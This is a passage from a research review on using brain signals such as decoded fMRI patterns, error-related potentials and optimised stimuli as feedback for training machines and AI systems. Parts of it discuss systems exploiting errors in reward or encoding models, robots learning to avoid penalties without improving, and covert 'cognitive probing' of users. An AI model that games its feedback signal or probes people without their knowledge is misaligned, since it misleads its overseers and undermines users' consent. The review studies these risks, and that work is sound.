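The pattern also bears on the objection, which applies to the faces too, that training changed only what people reported and not what they felt. A person who had just got into the habit of pressing 3 instead of 2 should do so for right and wrong answers alike. Cortese and colleagues count the difference as evidence against a mere habit, though the comparison between upward and downward training on this measure was not significant. They concede that the objection is "probably difficult to address empirically", since any measure of confidence can be dismissed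 as just another report. They suggest looking at how people use their confidence. People who have two sources of information usually rely more on the one they consider more reliable. If training really lowered their confidence in the dots, they should rely on the dots less when a second cue is available.

### Small samples from one institute

Only ten of the 18 people who started the confidence experiment went through the training. One person's data were corrupted, others could not or would not come back, and the researchers dropped the rest because the decoder's accuracy for them was below 55% in more than two regions, where guessing would give 50%. This screening makes sense, because the training can't reward a pattern that the decoder can't detect, but it means the result applies to people whose confidence is easy to decode. The face experiment appears not to have screened people this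 way, and its analysis includes all 24 people assigned to neurofeedback.

The confidence experiment had two further weaknesses. The experimenter knew which direction each person was training in and could have encouraged them differently without meaning to. The researchers also waited until two or five months after the training ended to ask participants to guess its order. Five of the nine they reached guessed correctly, but this is weak evidence of what participants knew during the training.

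Nobody has shown how long the change in liking lasts, because the only test came 20 minutes after training. The model's estimate for confidence is a loss of about 17% over a week. Chiba, Ide and colleagues (2025), in *PTSD therapy with fMRI-decoded neurofeedback bypassing conscious exposure*, cite earlier evidence that neurofeedback effects can persist for two to five months. Their planned trial of 58 patients with post-traumatic stress disorder therefore leaves six months between the real and the control training. Durability also matters outside treatment, because a change in liking that faded within days would hardly count as a change in standards.

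The most useful check would be a direct replication of the face experiment by an independent laboratory, but none seems to have been published. Few groups could attempt one. Cortese, Tanaka and colleagues (2021), in *The DecNef collection, fMRI data from closed-loop decoded neurofeedback experiments*, released the data from five early studies, including the two described here. Participants in all five were scanned at the same institute in Kyoto.

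The closest thing to a replication is a study of pain. In *Modulating Subjective Pain Perception with Decoded MNI-space Neurofeedback*, Berman, Cushing and colleagues (2024) ran a reversed-rule experiment with 16 people in Montreal. Seven earned money for strengthening a brain pattern that predicts pain, and nine for weakening it. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew who was in which group. The decoder was built from earlier recordings of other people's brains, so the researchers did not have to select participants who were easy to decode. The group rewarded for weakening the pattern learned to do so, and those who weakened it most gave lower pain ratings when the researchers heated their forearms afterwards. The other group did not learn to strengthen the pattern, and their pain ratings were unrelated to their performance in training.

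This is about half of what the face experiment found. There was also no equivalent of that experiment's finding that ratings of untrained faces didn't change. Participants had trained while watching dots drift to the left, but their later pain ratings were much the same whether or not the dots were on the screen. Expectation can't explain the difference between the groups, though, because eight of the nine people in the weakening group and six of the seven in the other believed they had been weakening the pattern. That belief may have worked against the seven who were supposed to strengthen it.

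In another double-blind trial, the brain response changed but reported fear did not. Cushing, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *A double-blind trial of decoded neurofeedback intervention for specific phobias*, studied people who feared at least two kinds of animal. The disc grew when activity in a visual region resembled the pattern for one feared animal, and another feared animal served as the comparison. Afterwards, the response of the amygdala, a region involved in reacting to threats, had fallen more for the trained animal than for the other one. Fear ratings did not change, as the researchers had predicted before the trial. They analysed 18 people instead of the planned 30, so they could have missed a small change in fear.

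The phobia trial rewarded a pattern that represented seeing an animal rather than fearing it, so its result isn't a failed replication. The face and confidence decoders were trained on people's own ratings. Training may change a report only when the decoder was built to predict that report, but two successes and one partial success are weak evidence for a general rule.

### When the person agrees with the trained signal

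Suppose a participant in the higher-preference group rated a face 5 before training. Afterwards, the decoder estimates 6 and the participant also rates it 6 (the numbers are invented). A developer who wanted to check the decoder's output before using it as a feedback signal would naturally ask the participant, who would truthfully confirm the new rating.

This kind of case is the hardest to detect because the training changed people's ratings of the faces along with their brain activity, so the ratings can't serve as an independent check. Someone who marks up a mediocre answer to encourage short ones can still admit in private that the answer was mediocre. People whose thumb twitches had silenced a hum had no opinion about the twitches that could have been mistaken for a second source of evidence.

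This report has so far defined a genuine evaluation as a response that has no consequences and that no reward has shaped. The final face ratings meet the first condition, since the bonus depended on the disc and nobody was paid for a rating. They fail the second because rewarding a brain pattern indirectly changed the ratings. The researchers could detect this only because they also had earlier ratings, 15 neutral faces left out of the training, and a second group trained under the opposite rule. A company collecting ratings from its users might have earlier ratings, but those alone would not be enough, because people also change their minds for good reasons.

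It is also unclear whether the training changed how much participants liked the 15 trained faces or only how they rated them. Ratings of the untrained faces did not change as well, so participants had not adopted a new standard for faces in general. The researchers could have let people choose which photographs to look at again, much as Cortese and colleagues propose testing confidence by what people do with it. If the choices had not followed the ratings, that would have suggested a trained habit of reporting, and the choices could have served as a better signal. If they had followed the ratings, the liking itself would have changed, and asking people what they like now could not have revealed what they would have liked without the training.

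## Error-related brain signals as rewards for cursors and robots

Decoded neurofeedback rewards a person for producing a brain pattern. Other researchers have done the reverse, using a person's brain response to reward a machine. When people see a cursor or a robot do something wrong, the voltage on their scalp changes within about half a second. Researchers call this change an error-related potential (ErrP), and software can treat it as a penalty. They like it as a feedback signal because people produce it without trying and perhaps can't suppress it.

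### A response to errors people notice

An ErrP is a brief change in the EEG after a person notices an error or an unexpected action. It can follow a person's own mistake, a machine's misreading of a command, or an error that the person merely watches. To measure it, researchers average many recordings and subtract:

ErrP = average response to errors − average response to correct actions

In an invented example, the average voltage 300 milliseconds after a movement might be 6 microvolts if the movement was wrong and 2 if it was right. The ErrP at that moment is the difference, 4 microvolts. In a single recording, other activity easily hides a difference this small, so a system that must react to each action needs a decoder.

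ErrPs have no standard shape. In their review *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2022) found that the peaks came at different times even in similar tasks. They warn that researchers could mistake almost any difference between averages for an ErrP. The signal probably originates in the anterior cingulate cortex, the front part of the region whose activity was decoded in the experiment on liking faces.

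A system that uses ErrPs is usually a passive brain-computer interface, which reads brain activity the user makes no effort to produce. With an active interface, a user might instead imagine moving a hand to move a cursor. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) describes ErrPs as "automatically and involuntarily generated". DFG's *The Reality and Limitations of Implicit Control based on Passive Brain-Computer Interfacing*, the final report of a German research project, similarly claims that people have little control over their emotional states and no way to keep a computer from reading them and acting on them. If ErrPs really are involuntary, they contain no strategic feedback for a developer to separate from the user's evaluation.

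### Cursors and robot arms that learned from a viewer

In 2015, Iturrate and colleagues reported three experiments with the same 12 volunteers. On separate days, the volunteers watched a cursor on a line of nine squares, a simulated robot arm and a real robot arm. Each day, the researchers first spent about 25 minutes training a decoder for that person, using about 350 movements, a fifth of them in the wrong direction. The machine then started moving at random, with no information about the target's location. After each movement it received −1 if the decoder detected an error and +1 if not. It learned by Q-learning, which applies the prediction-error rule described for neurofeedback to each possible action in each position.

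Although the decoders were right only about 74% of the time, the machines reached about 12 targets in 100 movements, compared with about 2 for a machine moving at random. The robot arms did about as well with targets that had not appeared during decoder training.

A decoder could have achieved this without detecting the viewer's judgement. If wrong movements mostly went left, for example, it might have detected the viewer's eyes moving left. Iturrate and colleagues therefore tested whether the same method could distinguish directions of movement when the viewer's judgement stayed the same. Its accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing.

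In *Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity*, Zander, Krol and colleagues (2016) used participants' brain signals to guide a cursor without telling them. The cursor jumped between the points of a 4-by-4 grid with a red target in one corner. At first it moved at random while the researchers collected data for the decoder. After that, whenever the decoder classified a jump as correct from the participant's brain activity, the cursor became more likely to move in that direction again. It typically needed 13 jumps to reach the target, compared with 27 when moving at random and 10 for a simulated cursor with perfect feedback. On a 6-by-6 grid, the figures were 23, 90 and 14. The 16 people who took part in this stage were unaware that they influenced the cursor.

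The researchers had, however, asked the participants to judge every jump as acceptable or not and to press one of two keys, although the presses did not steer the cursor. People who are deliberately evaluating a machine can therefore guide it without knowing it, but someone who glances at a robot while making lunch might give a much weaker signal. The decoder might also have picked up brain activity from preparing to press a key, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the activity the decoder relied on came mainly from the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and not from the areas that control the hand.

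### Why a poor decoder can teach, and when it misleads

A decoder that is wrong about a quarter of the time can still train a machine if its mistakes are random. Suppose it classifies both correct and wrong actions with 74% accuracy, and the machine receives +1 for "correct" and −1 for "error". The table shows these two cases and a third, a wrong action that the decoder usually classifies as correct.

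| Action | Decoded as correct | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 74% | 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48 |
| Wrong, with random misreadings | 26% | 0.26 − 0.74 = −0.48 |
| Wrong, but looks right to the decoder | 80% | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 |

In the first two cases, repetition solves the problem, and the machine soon learns to prefer the correct action. A single reading has a 26% chance of being wrong. If the misreadings are independent, the majority of five readings is wrong about 11% of the time, and the majority of 15 only about 2%.

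Repetition makes the third case worse. The wrong action receives an average reward of 0.60, compared with 0.48 for the correct one, so further readings strengthen the machine's preference for the wrong action. The decoder's overall accuracy barely reflects the problem. If the wrong action is one of 50 equally common actions, and the decoder classifies the other 49 with 74% accuracy, its overall accuracy is still 73%. As the machine learns, however, it comes to choose the wrong action most often. In the terms used for ratings, the decoder's mistakes act as noise in the first two cases and as an induced response in the third.

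### Robots trained on recordings

In the experiments of 2015 and 2016, the machine changed its behaviour while a person watched, but much of the newer work is not live in this way. At the Neuroadaptive Technology Conference (2022), Vukelić, Bui and Lingelbach described a study that was partly live. Five people watched a simulated robot arm make random movements, and the researchers collected 1,000 judgements per person, from either EEG or key presses. A neural network learned to predict those judgements, and its predictions then guided the arm's early training. The arm began to improve only after the person had finished giving feedback. EEG worked about as well as key presses with an accuracy of 70%.

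Kim and colleagues (2025) did without a live viewer altogether. Their simulated arm had to pick up a red can and carry it past obstacles. The reward from the brain signal was

reward = 1 − p

where p is the decoder's estimate of the probability that the person saw an error. The software added this to rewards for finishing the task and penalties for collisions. Late in training, the arm succeeded 39% of the time. Without the brain signal it never succeeded, and with a detailed reward based on an ideal path it succeeded 54% of the time. Kim and colleagues call the brain signal's performance comparable to that of the detailed reward, which is generous, though results varied a lot from run to run.

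The EEG came from a public dataset of 12 people who never saw the arm. Judging by the review by Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues, they had watched a different robot turn its head, sometimes in the wrong direction. Their recordings therefore contained no information about how close the arm came to a cereal box. For the reward to reflect the arm's performance, the software had to pair bad movements with recorded responses to errors, and its pairing rule determined which movements counted as bad. Kim and colleagues describe how they fed recordings to the decoder but not how they chose a recording for a given movement. The experiment is best seen as a test of whether a robot can learn from a reward as noisy as a decoded ErrP.

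In a second study with the same public recordings, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, varied how much the brain signal counted:

total reward = task reward + α(0.5 − p)

With this formula, a decoder that is completely unsure (p = 0.5) adds nothing, whereas the earlier formula would have given a reward of 0.5. The arm succeeded 22% of the time without the brain signal, 37% with α = 0.3 and 14% with α = 0.5. At the highest weight it also had the fewest collisions on average, and the researchers suggest that it had become too cautious. But in the first study, the highest weight tested, 0.7, produced the best results. The two formulas differ, so the weights are not directly comparable, but a developer can't assume that giving a helpful brain signal more weight will improve results further.

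### Blood flow and the missing judgement

A group at Tufts University measures blood flow instead of voltage. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines infrared light through the forehead to track changes in blood oxygen in the front of the brain. Movement disrupts it less than EEG, but the signal lags brain activity by 5 to 7 seconds. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025), 25 people watched or steered a robot arm, a lunar lander and the bird in the video game Flappy Bird.

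The researchers trained decoders to tell good performance from bad. The average F1 score, which combines the share of detections that were correct with the share of actual cases detected, was 67% for two levels of performance and 46% for three. Guessing would have given 50% and 33%. With two levels, decoders tested on people whose data they had not seen scored between 44% and 54%, so little of what they had learned carried over between people. Adding some data from the new person improved the scores.

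Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, then used recordings from 21 people to train a simulated robot arm. Adding the decoder's output to the reward made almost no difference, but adding it to the robot's Q-values (its estimates of the total reward each action would bring) sped up learning. When the researchers deliberately corrupted the decoder's output, the gain shrank, which they take as evidence that the gain came from the neural signal.

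The labels used to train the decoder complicate this conclusion. In the sessions where people only watched, the robot followed a nearly optimal policy for a while and then switched to worse actions, and software labelled each moment accordingly. Nobody asked participants to judge the robot, so those who missed the switch or preferred the second route got the same labels as everyone else. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that the labels might not reflect "the participant's true judgment". A perfect decoder trained this way would reproduce the software's labels, which the developers already had. The corruption test shows that accurate labels helped the robot, but they would have helped whatever their source.

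This work and Kim's studies leave two gaps. First, because the robots learned from recordings, viewers could not get used to them, lose patience or start reacting differently because a reaction had changed what the robot did. The studies therefore could not show what happens when a signal has consequences, as it does in neurofeedback. Second, the signal's target at Tufts was the agent's performance rather than the viewer's evaluation.

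A similar question arises with language models. In *Cognitive Feedback*, Harada and Oseki (2025) recorded EEG while annotators simply read text, and used software to infer their preferences from the recordings. They then used these preferences to train a language model to write with a particular emotional tone, and it did about as well as with explicit feedback. Tone is a convenient choice for this test because a brain response to cheerful words is useful for producing cheerful text, whether or not the reader thinks the text is any good. For a travel plan, the same response would favour a cheerful plan over an accurate one.

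### Badness, surprise and a bright target

Even in a live experiment with good labels, a decoder may respond to something other than the viewer's evaluation. Bad movements tend to be surprising, and in many experiments they also head away from a brightly coloured target. Iturrate's check on direction does not rule out this effect of the target, because it compared left with right and up with down, rather than movements towards and away from the target.

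*Isolating Affective Influences on Implicit Cursor Control* (Krol, Pawlitzki and colleagues, 2019) separated how a movement looked from whether it was good or bad by changing the goal. The cursor moved around a grid with only the centre highlighted. In one condition, participants understood that it should reach the centre, and in the other that it should stay away, so the same movement towards the centre was good in the first and bad in the second. A decoder that relied entirely on how the movement looked should have done equally well in both conditions, but it was 83% accurate when the centre was the goal and 71% accurate when the cursor was supposed to avoid it.

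The recordings also pointed to two processes. Activity at the back of the brain, where visual processing takes place, differed between movements towards and away from the centre, but not between the two goals. Activity at the front differed with both direction and goal. *Salience versus valence in implicit cursor control*, a fuller report on the same eight people, concludes that both visual salience (how much something stands out) and valence (whether it is good or bad for the viewer) contribute to the signal. With so few participants, this is a first indication. People may also have found it harder to keep in mind that the cursor should avoid the highlight, which could explain part of the gap in accuracy.

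Krol, Pawlitzki, Gramann and Zander presented a follow-up at the 2022 Neuroadaptive Technology Conference. They built one decoder that compared identical directions under different goals, and another that compared different directions with the same meaning. The first relied more on activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and the second more on activity towards the back of the brain. Unexpectedly, the sources of the signal depended on which goal participants had been given first. A decoder trained early in a session may therefore be measuring something slightly different later.

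It is harder to tell whether the signal reflects surprise or a bad outcome. Zander and colleagues interpret their signal as a response to a violated expectation. They suggest that participants kept expecting the cursor to make the appropriate move, even though it was moving at random. If so, participants expected roughly what they wanted, and the signal worked as an evaluation. Some evidence also suggests that ErrPs don't simply mark rare events. In Iturrate's experiments, errors were rare while the decoder was being trained, common when the machine began moving at random, and rare again as it learned, but decoding accuracy stayed about the same throughout.

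Surprise and evaluation might diverge more clearly with a household robot. Suppose the robot takes a clumsy route around the kitchen table every day. After a week, its owner still thinks the route is bad but is no longer surprised by it. If the ErrP tracks surprise, the penalty fades even though the owner's evaluation hasn't changed. Worse, the robot might be penalized the first time it tries a better route, because the change surprises the owner.

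The Tufts recordings suggest another way a robot could avoid a penalty. The "suboptimal" robot moved smoothly to the wrong place, whereas the "worst-case" robot moved abruptly and dropped or threw the block. A decoder that learned to recognise a reaction to abruptness would detect the worst failures well but would teach a robot to fail smoothly, as in the third row of the table.

### Whether people can control the signal

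"Involuntary" can mean that people do not decide to produce a response, or that they cannot influence it. The experiments support calling these responses involuntary in the first sense. Zander's participants could not have decided to steer a cursor they didn't know they were steering, and the decoder used only the first 450 milliseconds after each jump, which leaves little time for a deliberate response.

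They do not establish the second. Krol's participants responded differently to the same movement because the researchers had given them a different goal. A person could presumably set such a goal privately. Someone who wanted a robot to stay out of the kitchen might resolve to treat every step towards it as a mistake, whatever the robot was going there to do. The responses would be automatic, but they would count as strategic feedback because the person had arranged them on purpose. People could also weaken the signal by looking away or no longer caring. None of the experiments described here asked participants to fake or hide an ErrP, so how well this would work is unknown.

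People might also learn to change their ErrPs without knowing what they are changing, as in the face experiment. That experiment is only partial evidence, because its participants had six seconds to produce a pattern, while an ErrP lasts less than one. But once a robot acts on ErrPs, they have consequences, so operant conditioning becomes possible. If the robot stops and starts again each time it detects an ErrP, its owner may find the interruptions more annoying than the errors. Weaker responses would let the robot finish its task on time, so over weeks the owner might come to produce fewer strong ones.

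The existing studies are too short or too carefully designed to reveal this. Iturrate's sessions each lasted about two and a half hours and began with a new decoder. *EEG error-related potentials encode magnitude of errors and individual perceptual thresholds* provides better evidence of stability. Sixteen people moved a cursor in three sessions while the computer occasionally rotated its path, and decoders from one session transferred well to the others. However, the researchers varied the size of the rotations so that people would not adapt to them, whereas the owner of a robot that keeps making the same mistake could adapt.

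EEG also drifts for reasons unrelated to learning, such as electrodes drying out, so developers sometimes let the decoder adapt. *Error-related Potential driven Reinforcement Learning for adaptive Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025) uses two learning agents to keep up with this drift in a system that combines ErrPs with imagined movements, and tests them with a fast-paced game. But if the person has learned to respond differently, an adaptive decoder may adjust to that too, which would hide the change from anyone who monitors only the decoder's accuracy. Developers could help reveal such changes by occasionally showing the person deliberate, obvious errors and checking whether the response has weakened.

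### Brain signals for AI alignment

Several of these researchers propose using brain signals to align AI, that is, to make systems behave as people intend. Harada and Oseki point out that explicit labels are expensive and demand sustained attention. Kim and colleagues add that pressing buttons interrupts whatever the person is doing. Santaniello and colleagues note that brain signals could also let people who cannot move or speak train a robot. Zander and colleagues argue that reading a judgement directly from the brain avoids the time and effort of turning it into a command.

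The case for using brain signals as rewards is strongest for people with severe paralysis, who may have few other ways to correct a machine, and for physical mistakes that are obvious at once. It is weaker for the outputs of a language model. An ErrP depends on the person noticing an error, so it would not have exposed the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object, because the evaluators believed what they saw. It also would not flag a travel plan that sends someone to a closed museum, unless the reader already knew the opening hours. Readers do much of their evaluation of such outputs by deliberating, which brain signals bypass, and they may come to value a correction they disliked at first.

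Brain signals may therefore reduce deliberate misreporting but leave the other problems in place or make them harder to see. A user can look at an old rating and say it was a mistake, but few people could do that with half a second of EEG.

### Machines that ask without telling

In Zander's experiment, each jump of the cursor also tested how the participant would react. Krol and Zander later called this method cognitive probing. A system repeatedly presents something, records the brain's automatic response, updates its model of the person and uses the model to choose what to present next. In its final report, DFG identifies cognitive probing as a way for computers to become more autonomous, and warns that this could threaten people's control over their own actions.

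Zander and colleagues give the example of an electronic book that changes its story according to the reader's emotional responses. The reader would not need to know that the system existed. The same book could introduce characters of different religions or political parties and record which ones the reader liked. By the arithmetic above, a decoder with 74% accuracy would need about 15 independent readings to answer a yes-or-no question with 98% reliability, and a novel has room for that many. This assumes that the reader responds consistently and that the decoder can detect the response. No study described here has tried anything like it.

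People can decline to answer a survey by leaving it blank, but they may not notice a probe's question, so agreeing to wear a headset does not mean agreeing to each question. Zander and colleagues acknowledge this danger to informed consent and say users should always have full information about a system's goals and actions. They also describe such systems as having an agenda, since the system selects the questions and can steer the interaction to suit its own purpose.

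For now, the equipment and the need for calibration limit covert use. Zander's participants wore caps with 64 electrodes, and most decoders need a calibration session in which the system knows which actions are errors. Researchers are working to remove that step. In an earlier experiment by Iturrate and colleagues, described in the review by Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues, a system inferred where eight people wanted a cursor to go while learning to decode their ErrPs, without any calibration. This was possible because there were only 25 possible targets, and only the right one fit all the responses. The method reached more correct targets than standard calibration did, but also more wrong ones, perhaps because the system sometimes moved the cursor to gather information rather than toward the target, which may have confused the viewers.

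*Self-Calibrating BCIs* (Grizou, de la Torre-Ortiz and Ruotsalo, 2025) extends the idea from identifying a position on a grid to identifying a face that a person has in mind. Its algorithm uses the person's EEG responses to a series of other faces, again without labelled examples. Such a system shows images to learn from the responses, and a system that selects images for the responses they draw could also select them to make a particular response as strong as possible.

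## Images and sentences optimised to produce a brain response

Software can learn which images or sentences strengthen a particular brain response, then find or create new ones that strengthen it in other people. Neuroscientists use this method to discover what a brain region responds to. It also shows how a system could induce responses whether or not its output is any good, because the search selects only for the strength of the response.

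### Predict, search, test

Most of these studies follow the same steps. Researchers show people many stimuli, record their brain responses and fit an encoding model, which predicts the response from the stimulus. (A decoder does the reverse, predicting something like a rating from brain activity.) The researchers use the encoding model to score many candidates or steer an image generator, and keep the stimuli with the most extreme predicted responses. They then show these stimuli to people, preferably new participants, and check whether the responses change as predicted.

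An encoding model can be a simple weighted sum, like the decoder in the experiment on liking faces, except that its inputs describe the stimulus and usually come from inside a neural network that has processed it. A common way to choose the weights, ridge regression, minimises

sum of squared prediction errors + λ × sum of squared weights

The second term keeps the weights small, which helps when there are more weights than the data can pin down.

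The final test is needed because a search for extreme predictions also finds the model's largest errors. Suppose 1,000 sentences would all produce a response of 5, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest prediction will typically be about 8.2, but that sentence will still produce a response of 5. Searching more sentences makes the gap bigger. A language model optimised against a reward model can exploit the reward model's errors in the same way.

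### Sentences for the language network

For *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) had five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in an fMRI scanner. They measured the average activity of the language network, a set of regions in the left frontal and temporal lobes, and predicted it from the internal activity of GPT2-XL, an early language model. For sentences not used in the fitting, predicted and measured responses correlated at 0.38, and noise in the recordings limited the achievable correlation to about 0.56.

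The researchers then scored about 1.8 million sentences and selected 250 "drive" sentences with very high predicted responses and 250 "suppress" sentences with very low ones. Three new people read these mixed in with the original 1,000. The average response was 85.7% higher for drive sentences than for the original ones, and 97.5% lower for suppress sentences.

When four more people read the sentences in blocks of a single type, the differences were 12.9% and 56.6%. The direction of the effect was the same, but its size depended heavily on how the researchers presented the sentences. The model also predicted responses to groups of sentences better than responses to individual ones. Across all 1,500 sentences, the correlation was 0.43, and even a perfect model would have reached only about 0.62 because people's responses differ.

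The sentences meant to drive brain responses included "Turin loves me not, nor will", and those meant to suppress them included "We were sitting on the couch". Sentences that produced stronger responses tended to get lower ratings from other people for grammar (a correlation of −0.31), plausibility (−0.30) and positive content (−0.22). If a developer mistook activity in the language network for approval and trained a writing assistant on it, the training would favour odd and ungrammatical sentences.

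Tuckute and colleagues also used software to rewrite random sentences instead of selecting existing ones. In two people, the rewritten drive sentences raised the response by 57%, but the rewritten suppress sentences did not lower it. The researchers think this is because the rewriting often produced something like a list of words, which the encoding model had never been fitted on.

The main experiment worked on people whose brain data had not been used to fit the model. A company could therefore fit such a model to a few volunteers in a scanner and use it to choose text for millions of other users. The effect on any one user might be small, but covert use would not require users to wear caps or complete calibration sessions, which limit systems based on error signals.

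### Images for face regions and the amygdala

Similar work on vision began with animals. In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis* (2019), Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo generated images that pushed neural activity at chosen sites in V4, a visual area of the monkey brain, above the levels that occur naturally.

In *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023) built encoding models, which predict brain responses to images, from existing recordings of eight people who had each viewed thousands of photographs. They targeted three regions that respond mainly to faces, bodies and words. For each region, they selected 40 photographs with the highest predicted responses and 40 with average predictions, then used an image generator to create two matching sets. Six new people viewed all 480 images. In every target region,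 the images with the highest predicted responses produced significantly stronger responses than those with average predictions, and the difference was larger in people whose responses the model predicted more accurately.

Personalising the images added less. Gu and colleagues adjusted the model to each participant and generated new images to target one face region. In that region, participants responded only 0.07 standardised units more strongly to their own images than to images made for others, and the difference was not significant. In three untargeted face regions, the difference was significant but still only 0.11 to 0.18 units.

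*Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) reports a smaller test with two people. Images optimised for a region produced significantly stronger responses there than images optimised for other regions did, but in only three of five regions for one person and one of five for the other.

The amygdala, which helps process emotion, is more closely tied to evaluation than the visual regions are. *NeuroVolve* (Chen, Jamison and colleagues, 2025) started with 65 photographs that were expected to have little effect on the amygdala. Software made one version of each to raise the predicted response and another to lower it. Because the software might exploit errors in its encoding model, the researchers chose the final images with a separately fitted model. The precaution is sensible, but both models learned from the same eight people's recordings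 and may share some errors.

The images designed to raise the response mostly showed faces with strong expressions, and those designed to lower it mostly showed buildings and vehicles. Six new people viewed these images, the original photographs, and the photographs with the highest and lowest predicted responses. Differences between these five sets accounted for about a third of the variation in average response between images. The "high" images produced stronger responses than the original photographs, but the "low" images did not produce significantly weaker ones (p = 0.088). Neither set outperformed the photographs with the most extreme predictions, so selecting existing photographs, such as smiling faces for a high response, would have worked about as well as generating images.

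A stimulus can also produce a response without resembling what normally causes it. In *Deep Sound Synthesis Reveals Novel Category-Defining Sound Features*, researchers synthesised sounds from the activity of brain regions that respond selectively to speech or music. The sounds had unnatural features not normally associated with either, but they still produced speech-like and music-like responses in listeners' brains and behaviour.

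### Learning during the scan

In these studies of people, the researchers prepared all the stimuli before each scan. In a closed-loop system, a person's response to one stimulus helps determine the next. Gallitto, Englert and colleagues (2025) built one in *Towards generative AI-based fMRI paradigms*, using a reinforcement learning algorithm and a flickering checkerboard. The algorithm set the checkerboard's contrast and flicker speed. In each trial, the participant watched the checkerboard for 5 seconds and rested for 11, and the strength of the response in the primary visual cortex became the algorithm's reward. A run of 35 trials took a little over nine minutes.

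Ten people completed two runs each, and in all 20 the learner settled on the highest contrast. This is correct, since the visual cortex is known to respond more to higher contrast. The flicker results are less convincing. Gallitto and colleagues report an average preference of 18 flickers per second, a speed the learner almost never chose. It chose the slowest or fastest available speed in 19 of the 20 runs, and for six of the ten people its choice changed from one run to the other. The learner may have had too few trials to find the best speed, or speed may have had little effect.

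The researchers also report that the learner's predictions ended up within 12.7% of the measured response on average. This figure measures prediction accuracy, not an increase in brain activity. Still, the experiment shows that a brain response can train a machine to produce more of whatever causes it, in this case a high-contrast checkerboard that served no goal of the participants.

*MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used EEG to guide an image generator. Most of the tests replaced the person with a model that predicted EEG from images, but ten people also took part in a live version. Each memorised a target image, then viewed a series of generated images while software used the EEG to make the next ones closer to the target. Over ten rounds, participants rated the images as increasingly similar to what they remembered. The evidence that the EEG scores tracked these ratings is weaker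 because it comes from only six people. The researchers excluded the other four for poor recordings, without documenting a threshold.

In a separate task, the same software was used to make people feel more positive. Average ratings of how happy the images made them rose from 0.45 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. The software learned from these ratings, so the result is not evidence that it can find pleasant images from brain activity. The ratings may well have been sincere, since some pictures are more pleasant than others.

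### Playlists guided by decoded pleasure

The experiment closest to one on approval used music. In *A chill brain-music interface for enhancing music chills with personalized playlists* (2025), Kondoh, Etani and colleagues recorded EEG from inside the ear while people listened to three songs that had given them chills and three that another participant had chosen. For each person, they trained a decoder to tell the two kinds of song apart from the EEG, and it averaged 74% accuracy on held-out data. They trained a second model to predict the person's pleasure from the sound of a song.

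The researchers used this second model to rank 7,225 songs and build four playlists for each person, two meant to increase pleasure and two to reduce it. In each pair, one playlist relied on sound alone, while software updated the other's ranking after each song using the pleasure the decoder estimated from the EEG.

The most informative comparison is between the two playlists meant to increase pleasure:

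| Measure | With EEG | Without EEG | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of chills | 10.5 | 9.5 | No |
| Pleasure rating (0–100) | 69 | 60 | No |
| Pleasure decoded from EEG | Higher | Lower | Yes |

The software raised the signal it was optimising, but the listeners did not clearly report more pleasure. The system may have learned to induce the signal without making the music more enjoyable, or it may have found slightly better songs and 20 listeners were too few to confirm it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in pleasure ratings runs from −4 to +22 points, so the experiment can't rule out a substantial benefit.

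The decoder may also have measured something other than pleasure. People know their favourite songs well, so it may have learned to detect familiarity. Of the two playlists that did not use EEG, the one meant to increase pleasure had slightly lower decoder estimates, although listeners rated it 9 points higher. Neither difference was significant, but a good measure of pleasure should have differed in the same direction as the ratings.

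### What an experiment on approval would need

Most of the regions in these studies process sights, sounds or language, and none of the studies used their activity as a substitute for the person's judgement. The participants also had no stake in the quality of the images or sentences, so a strong response to a checkerboard, for example, did not mislead anyone about how good it was. The studies therefore show that software can induce a brain response, but not that a system learning from approval would do so at the expense of quality.

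To test this, researchers would need a signal that tracks evaluation. *Music-to My Brain*, a 2026 preprint, uses an EEG marker of activity in the ventral striatum, part of the brain's reward system. The marker is a plausible candidate, but participants learned to raise it themselves, and their favourite music became more pleasurable as they succeeded. A high reading might therefore reflect the listener's effort instead of the quality of the song. Participants in a test of approval should have no reason to control the signal. The decoder's training examples should also include familiar things that people dislike, so that the decoder can't rely on familiarity.

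The outputs would also need a quality that researchers can check independently. Travel plans would work, because researchers can check details such as whether a museum is open on a given day. Software with no information about the plans' accuracy could adjust their wording and content to strengthen the signal. New participants would then rate the plans twice, before and after learning which details were wrong. If the signal and the first ratings rose but accuracy and the second ratings did not, the software would have learned to induce approval. If all four rose, it would have found better plans.

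*From Predefined Auditory Stimuli to Brain-Guided Generative Auditory Neuroscience* (Li and He, 2026) proposes judging brain-guided methods against matched alternatives that use no brain data. Here, the alternative could be the same software, given the same number of attempts but with ordinary ratings as its reward. A comparison with unoptimised plans alone would not show that the brain signal contributed anything. Some participants could also receive plans optimised for someone else's brain, as in Gu's experiment, to show whether the software had learned about the individual or about people in general.

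Such an experiment would have to be larger than most of those described here. If the true difference in pleasure between Kondoh's two playlists were the 9 points observed, a study would need about 70 listeners to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

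## Trainers who teach with rewards, and agents that change their feedback

Participants in most of the experiments on optimised images and sentences had no reason to control their brain responses, but people who train an agent with reward buttons have a reason to control their presses, because the presses determine what the agent does next. Research on such trainers began well before RLHF, using video games, virtual dogs and small robots. It shows that a trainer's praise often means something other than "this was good", and that an agent's design can change how much feedback people give and what they give it for.

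### Two ways to use a trainer's reward

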